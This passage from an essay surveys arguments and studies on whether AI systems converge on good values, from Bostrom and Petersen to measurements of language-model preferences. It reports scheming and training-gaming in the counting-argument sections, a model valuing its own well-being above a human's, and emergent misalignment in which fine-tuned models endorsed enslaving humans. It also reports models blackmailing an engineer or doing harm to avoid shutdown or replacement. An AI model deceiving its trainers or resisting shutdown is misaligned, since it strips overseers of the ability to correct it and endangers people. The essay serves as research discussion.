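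Bostrom describes a stronger reason for an AI to become trustworthy. Other parties may refuse to make a deal unless they know the AI will keep its side. The AI could then gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting them verify the change. This is an exception to his expectation that agents will protect their final goals. But it requires a reliable way to inspect an AI's goals, which nobody has, and it protects only those the AI needs to make promises to.

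### Would intelligence bring moral insight?

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently rational agent would recognize moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers partly by appeal to David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume is right, an AI could know every moral truth and remain indifferent. Bostrom adds that his thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong, because an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Or the agent might be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths.

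That last reply protects the thesis partly through its definition of intelligence. Even if a pure planner could in theory lack morals, real superhuman systems would be moral if broad understanding of the world always included a moral understanding that compelled action, but nobody has shown that it does. An AI that predicts people well has to know what they consider wrong, just as a historian of religion has to know what believers consider sinful, but neither has to agree.

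The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a related view, that having a consistent policy for acting is enough to commit an agent to morality. Allan Gibbard objects that a perfectly consistent Caligula could set out to maximize suffering.

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) offers an argument that does not assume Korsgaard is right. It starts from the difficulty of specifying even a simple-sounding goal. An AI that is supposed to maximize paperclips needs a definition of "paperclip" that settles whether staples count, and whether a clip still counts if it is 20 nanometers long or if no paper is left to hold together. Programmers can't answer every question like this in advance, so the AI has to work out the details of its goal itself.

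If the AI judges a new version of its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, but without a standard the change is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is coherence. The AI can look for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, without treating any one part as fixed.

Petersen thinks this search would lead to ethics. To plan coherently, an AI must count on its future selves to share its goals. Software can be copied and altered, so an AI will see no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor. If its successors inherit its goals, it can regard itself as inheriting the goals of its predecessors, including its designers. No sharp line separates those designers from the rest of humanity either. In his view, an AI that tries to make its goals cohere with everyone else's is reasoning ethically.

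The weakest step in the argument is from successors to designers. An AI has an obvious reason to want its successors to continue its work, but it doesn't follow that it should adopt its designers' aims. People know that natural selection shaped them to have descendants, yet many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. An AI could likewise treat its designers' intentions as a fact about where it came from.

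Petersen puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He notes that several plausible claims are much less plausible together than each is alone. For example, five independent claims that are each 79% likely have only a 31% chance of all being true. He also excludes AI systems whose goals are simple enough to specify exactly, which he says would still put us in serious trouble.

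### Counting possible goals

If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, then according to a counting argument, a superhuman AI probably won't have them. The argument is that the AI could have a vast number of possible goals and that people would survive only a tiny share of them.

Belrose and Pope criticize a version of this argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training to pursue other goals later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that many goals could motivate a schemer, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones, so we should expect training to produce schemers, other things equal.

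Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and their sums can take 19,999 values. If researchers train a network on 992 of these pairs, the number of ways to fill in the rest of the table is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

Almost all networks that fit the training sums give wrong answers to nearly all other sums. Yet in a real experiment, the trained network learned to solve new sums. Bad solutions are not generally out of reach of training. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others, and found such networks close to the good ones that normal training finds. Training therefore does not pick at random among the networks that fit its examples.

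Defenders of counting arguments reply in the comments on the essay that one should weight possibilities by simplicity before counting them. In a common version, each extra bit needed to describe a possibility halves its probability. An addition table full of random errors takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so the weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it doesn't favor the goal the developers intended. If that goal takes 30 bits to describe, and another goal that produces equally good behavior in training takes 20, the unintended goal is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely.

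One commenter raised a case that supports both sides. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned the unintended goal of going right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. When they put the coin elsewhere in about 2% of the training games, the AI learned to collect it.

The fix worked because an AI now lost points if it simply went right. Another commenter argued that this would not work on an AI that understood it was in training. Such an AI could behave well whatever its goal was, to avoid having its parameters changed, so no training example would distinguish the goals. The commenter granted that deception takes extra computation, because the system must track both the truth and its story, but thought this might be only a tiny obstacle. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce scheming,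 and put the chance of it arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a position in between. It uses a problem about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inside the circle depends on how one chooses it:

| Method of choosing the line | Chance |
|---|---|
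| Pick its two ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle | 1/2 |
| Pick its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

The word "random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the process. Likewise, the share of AI goals that are safe depends on how one lists the goals, and no list is obviously the right one. A commenter objected that safe goals would be rare on almost any list, unless its maker deliberately included specific information about what people want. The original poster replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection has produced legs many times.

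Counting possible goals is therefore a reason not to assume that an AI's goals will be safe, but it doesn't show that they almost certainly won't be. Evolution produced legs because animals that could move around did better. To expect safe goals, one would need to identify something in AI training that selects for them as effectively.

### Whether human text changes the odds

Training data is the most obvious possible source of human-compatible goals. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains a lot of specific information about what people want. Belrose and Pope argue that if people pursue certain goals in the data, a model that imitates the data well will behave as if it had similar goals. On their view of what goals are, the model has no "real" goals beyond those shown in its behavior.

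Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people is different from being like them. A model can learn what drunk people write without getting drunk, and what people write about betraying a friend without becoming a friend. They are right that imitation does not require human values, since a good actor can play many characters. But their argument doesn't establish which values a model has after developers train it further to play one helpful character in nearly every conversation.

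Some defenders of counting arguments also think training makes an enormous difference. One commenter on the May 2026 post, using numbers invented for illustration, put the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly at one in $10^{9999}$. Starting from a model trained on human text raised this to about 20%, and later training raised it to perhaps 50%. The final estimate depends almost entirely on the details of training, so the disagreement is mainly about those details. Studies that measure the values language models express bear on them more directly than analogies with actors or evolution.

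The influence of human text might also weaken if developers train models mainly on whether they complete difficult tasks, because strategies that work could gradually replace habits learned from human writing.

### Why variety in design does not settle the question

Systems can share a design, a goal, both or neither, and the game programs provide an example of each case:

| | Same goal | Different goals |
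|---|---|---|
| Same design | Two AlphaZero runs on ordinary chess | AlphaZero with stalemate as a draw, and with stalemate as a win |
| Different designs | AlphaZero and Stockfish | AlphaZero at ordinary chess, Fairy-Stockfish at losing chess |

People who expect AI to be dangerous can't argue that its goals will be strange merely because its internal structure is. Evidence that different models represent the world in similar ways doesn't justify optimism either, since one system could use knowledge of human biology to develop medicines and another could use the same knowledge to make poisons.

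Variety does affect how the risk is spread. Suppose five developers each build a superhuman system, and each system has an 80% chance of having human-compatible goals. If all five are copies of one system, there is an 80% chance that all are safe and a 20% chance that none is. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five are safe is only

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

but the probability that at least one is safe is over 99.9%. Whether independence is better depends on what a single system can do. If one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that the others couldn't prevent, five independent attempts are much more dangerous than five copies. If one safe system could protect people from the rest, the independent attempts are far better.

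## Language models: whether their values converge

Current language models provide a natural experiment on whether separately built AI systems end up with the same values. Several companies build them, and each trains its models toward its own idea of good conduct. But the models have similar architectures and overlapping training text. So if they share values, the cause could be their capability, the human writing they all learned from, or training toward similar ideals.

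Text mostly shapes a model during pre-training, when a network learns to predict text and becomes a base model. Deliberate training mostly acts during post-training, when the developer turns the base model into an assistant, partly by showing it good answers and partly by rewarding them. Some developers write down the conduct they want, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. In these studies, a model's values are whatever it tends to favor when it has to choose, whether or not they are final goals.

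### Preferences that grow more alike with scale

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose the outcome they preferred by answering "A" or "B". They were asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first.

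They then estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning how much the model values it. Because the answers vary, they treated each utility as a bell curve with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If both variances are 0.5, a gap of 1 means that the model picks $x$ 84% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98%.

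The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models had them in less than 1% of sets of three options, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

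Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test also had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause. Noise could also explain part of the trend. Suppose two small models have identical preferences, but half the variation in each one's measured utilities is random. The correlation between these measurements would be only about 0.5, and it would rise as the models became more consistent, even if their preferences never changed.

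Some of the preferences clash with what most people would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers $N$ of lives in different countries and fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

for each country. If two countries have the same $a$, one life in the first is worth $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$ lives in the second. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although it may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

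Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed, as Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence predicts, but they tended to disfavor outcomes that would give an AI power through force. Mazeika and colleagues note that their results do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

### The same model in different tasks

The models' preferences stayed largely the same when Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions, relabeled the options and translated them into seven languages. The task a model is doing when it chooses matters more than the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task.

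The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. The rate depends exponentially on the gap between utilities, so a modest change in the gap can change the rate this much. With $a=1$, a rate of ten lives for one corresponds to a gap of 2.3, and moving the gap by 0.9 in either direction changes the rate to about four to one or 25 to one. The ten-to-one figure for GPT-4o is therefore much less certain than the finding that the model has an order of preference at all.

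In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task significantly altered their choices in 111 of 300 tests, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, so greater capability did not make preferences more fixed in this experiment. But all five models shifted in the same direction, toward poorer countries when writing a video script and toward richer ones when they had no task. Models can therefore share similar responses to context as well as preferences.

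The preferences a model shows in forced choices may also have little effect on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which measured preferences predicted the models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

### Ten models and ten values

The most striking evidence for convergence comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote multiple-choice questions in which each answer is an action that expresses one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. They counted how often each of five American and five Chinese models chose each value.

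The correlation between the two sets of ten frequencies was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people from the United States, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast between models and people is smaller than it looks, because some of the apparent variety among people is sampling noise. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions, but each person answered about 110. For a value that someone chooses 10% of the time, the typical sampling error is about 3 percentage points with 110 questions and about a quarter of a point with 15,000. Models that choose a value equally often may also make different decisions, since two models could each choose benevolence in 15% of cases but in different cases.

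The average model also closely resembled the average person, with a correlation of 0.99. One would expect this if models learned a typical human outlook from text, or if developers trained them to give advice most people approve of. Capability alone would be unlikely to produce such a close match.

Agreement was weaker when the models filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average correlation with the other models was 0.70, while the others all correlated with each other above 0.85. A model's questionnaire answers also predicted its choices in the advice scenarios poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. For people, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

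### How developers' models differ

Averages over ordinary dilemmas can hide differences in hard cases. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had AI models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, without any caveats.

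Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 then rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when, for example, six models score 5 and six score 2.

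In more than 220,000 of over 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of them diverged. These figures do not show how often models disagree in everyday use, because the scenarios were meant to be difficult and twelve models form 66 pairs that could disagree. The pattern of disagreement is more informative:

| Developer | Values its models expressed more often |
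|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence |
| Google and xAI | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

For example, three Claude models would not simply hand over code for a programming assignment and offered to teach the user instead. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 each told an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others, but this value did not clearly divide the models by developer.

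Models that follow the same specification can disagree too. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five passed in 76% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in only 18% of those where they disagreed strongly with one another. The specification was partly at fault, because it tells models to assume good intentions and to avoid helping with harm, and some requests make it impossible to do both. The judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so a written specification leaves considerable room for interpretation.

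The studies by Huang and Zhang are compatible. Models agree on which values usually matter most but differ on what to do when two good values conflict, much as their representations match on broad categories but not on fine detail.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that it was surprisingly easy to change a model's values without also changing what it can do, which should be hard if capability determined values. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws.

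The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers, it said that AIs should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

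Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it. The effect also almost disappeared when users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code.

The fine-tuned models could still understand questions and write sensible sentences. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect with sets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and about 99% were coherent. This shows that the hostile answers did not come from a general breakdown. Fine-tuning may still have weakened some abilities, since a model can write coherently and do badly on difficult tasks. Researchers at OpenAI found that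 a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined why the effect is stronger on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried taught a model the narrow task equally well while keeping it clearly better aligned elsewhere. What a model learns from a few thousand examples thus depends partly on associations it already had.

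### When training in good values carries over

Training a model to behave well can have equally indirect effects. In earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how to prevent this in Anthropic's models. It suggests that safety training, which was mostly conversations, had not covered situations where a model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

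If that explanation is right, separately built models share this fault because they were trained on the same stories, and the blackmail is not evidence that capable systems inevitably act this way.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on three scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Before the extra training, it did so 22% of the time:

| Extra training | Misbehavior afterwards |
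|---|---|
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 3% |
| A larger set of such scenarios, 85 million tokens | About 1% |

The researchers got about the same result as in the last row by training on only 3 million tokens of very different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. This training also did better on a broader check of the model's behavior than training on scenarios close to the test, which mainly improved the test score. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%.

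In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it would last through training that rewards cheating.

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the results from May, which also included training that failed to carry over, but it suggests that seven months later Anthropic still couldn't rely on its training to generalize.

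Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell from a model's text whether it behaves well for the reasons its developers intended.

### Capability, human text or deliberate training

The best evidence on causes comes from experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications recommended the same cheeses, but one justified the choice by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

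The two copies had the same architecture, the same pre-training and nearly the same abilities, so deliberate training must have caused the difference. The method also worked on more serious conduct. In scenarios where a model could do harm to avoid being replaced, it reduced misbehavior from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another.

Pre-training can make models' values diverge as well as converge, and later training does not erase these effects. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) examined reward models, which score answers during post-training and so help determine what an assistant learns. Models built on Meta's Llama favored words related to agency, such as "achievement," while those built on Google's Gemma favored words related to communion, such as "friendship." The difference remained when both received identical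 preference data and fine-tuning, and the paper traced it to the base models.

Studies of word choice give similarly mixed evidence about when in training models become alike. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words, such as the name of a tree. When the prompt was to pick any word, 46% of the responses were "serendipity". Heavily post-trained assistants from major companies gave the most conventional answers, and lightly post-trained models gave the least conventional. Yet *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that base models already converge on the same few metaphors, such as time as a river or a thief, when the prompt contains examples or casts them as an assistant. Post-training may therefore bring out a similarity that pre-training created. The same could be true of values, though evidence about metaphors does not establish this.

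The evidence suggests that the shared values come mainly from human text and similar deliberate training. Text would explain why the average model resembles the average person. Deliberate training would explain why assistants from rival companies all give considerate advice, and why their priorities differ where the companies' aims differ. There is little evidence that capability by itself produces particular values, since models with nearly the same abilities can acquire different ones. Capability may still matter indirectly, because a more capable model can learn the values in its training more fully and apply them more consistently.

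No study has yet varied all three factors together. Researchers could do so by rewriting one collection of documents in two versions that contain the same facts but whose narrators admire different things. They would train small and large models from scratch on each version, then give each model one of two specifications. With two sizes, two texts and two specifications, there would be eight kinds of model:

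| Main cause of shared values | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Capability | Large models agree more than small ones, even with different texts and specifications |
| Human text | Models with the same text agree, whatever their size and specification |
| Deliberate training | Models with the same specification agree, whatever their size and text |

Small models give noisier answers, which could be mistaken for a difference in values, so the researchers would have to correct for that noise. They should also test each model before and after it learns its specification, in several kinds of task, and measure both its behavior and its stated preferences. The result would apply most directly to models of the sizes tested. A much larger model might reflect on its values and revise them, and only experiments at that scale could show whether different models would revise theirs in the same direction.
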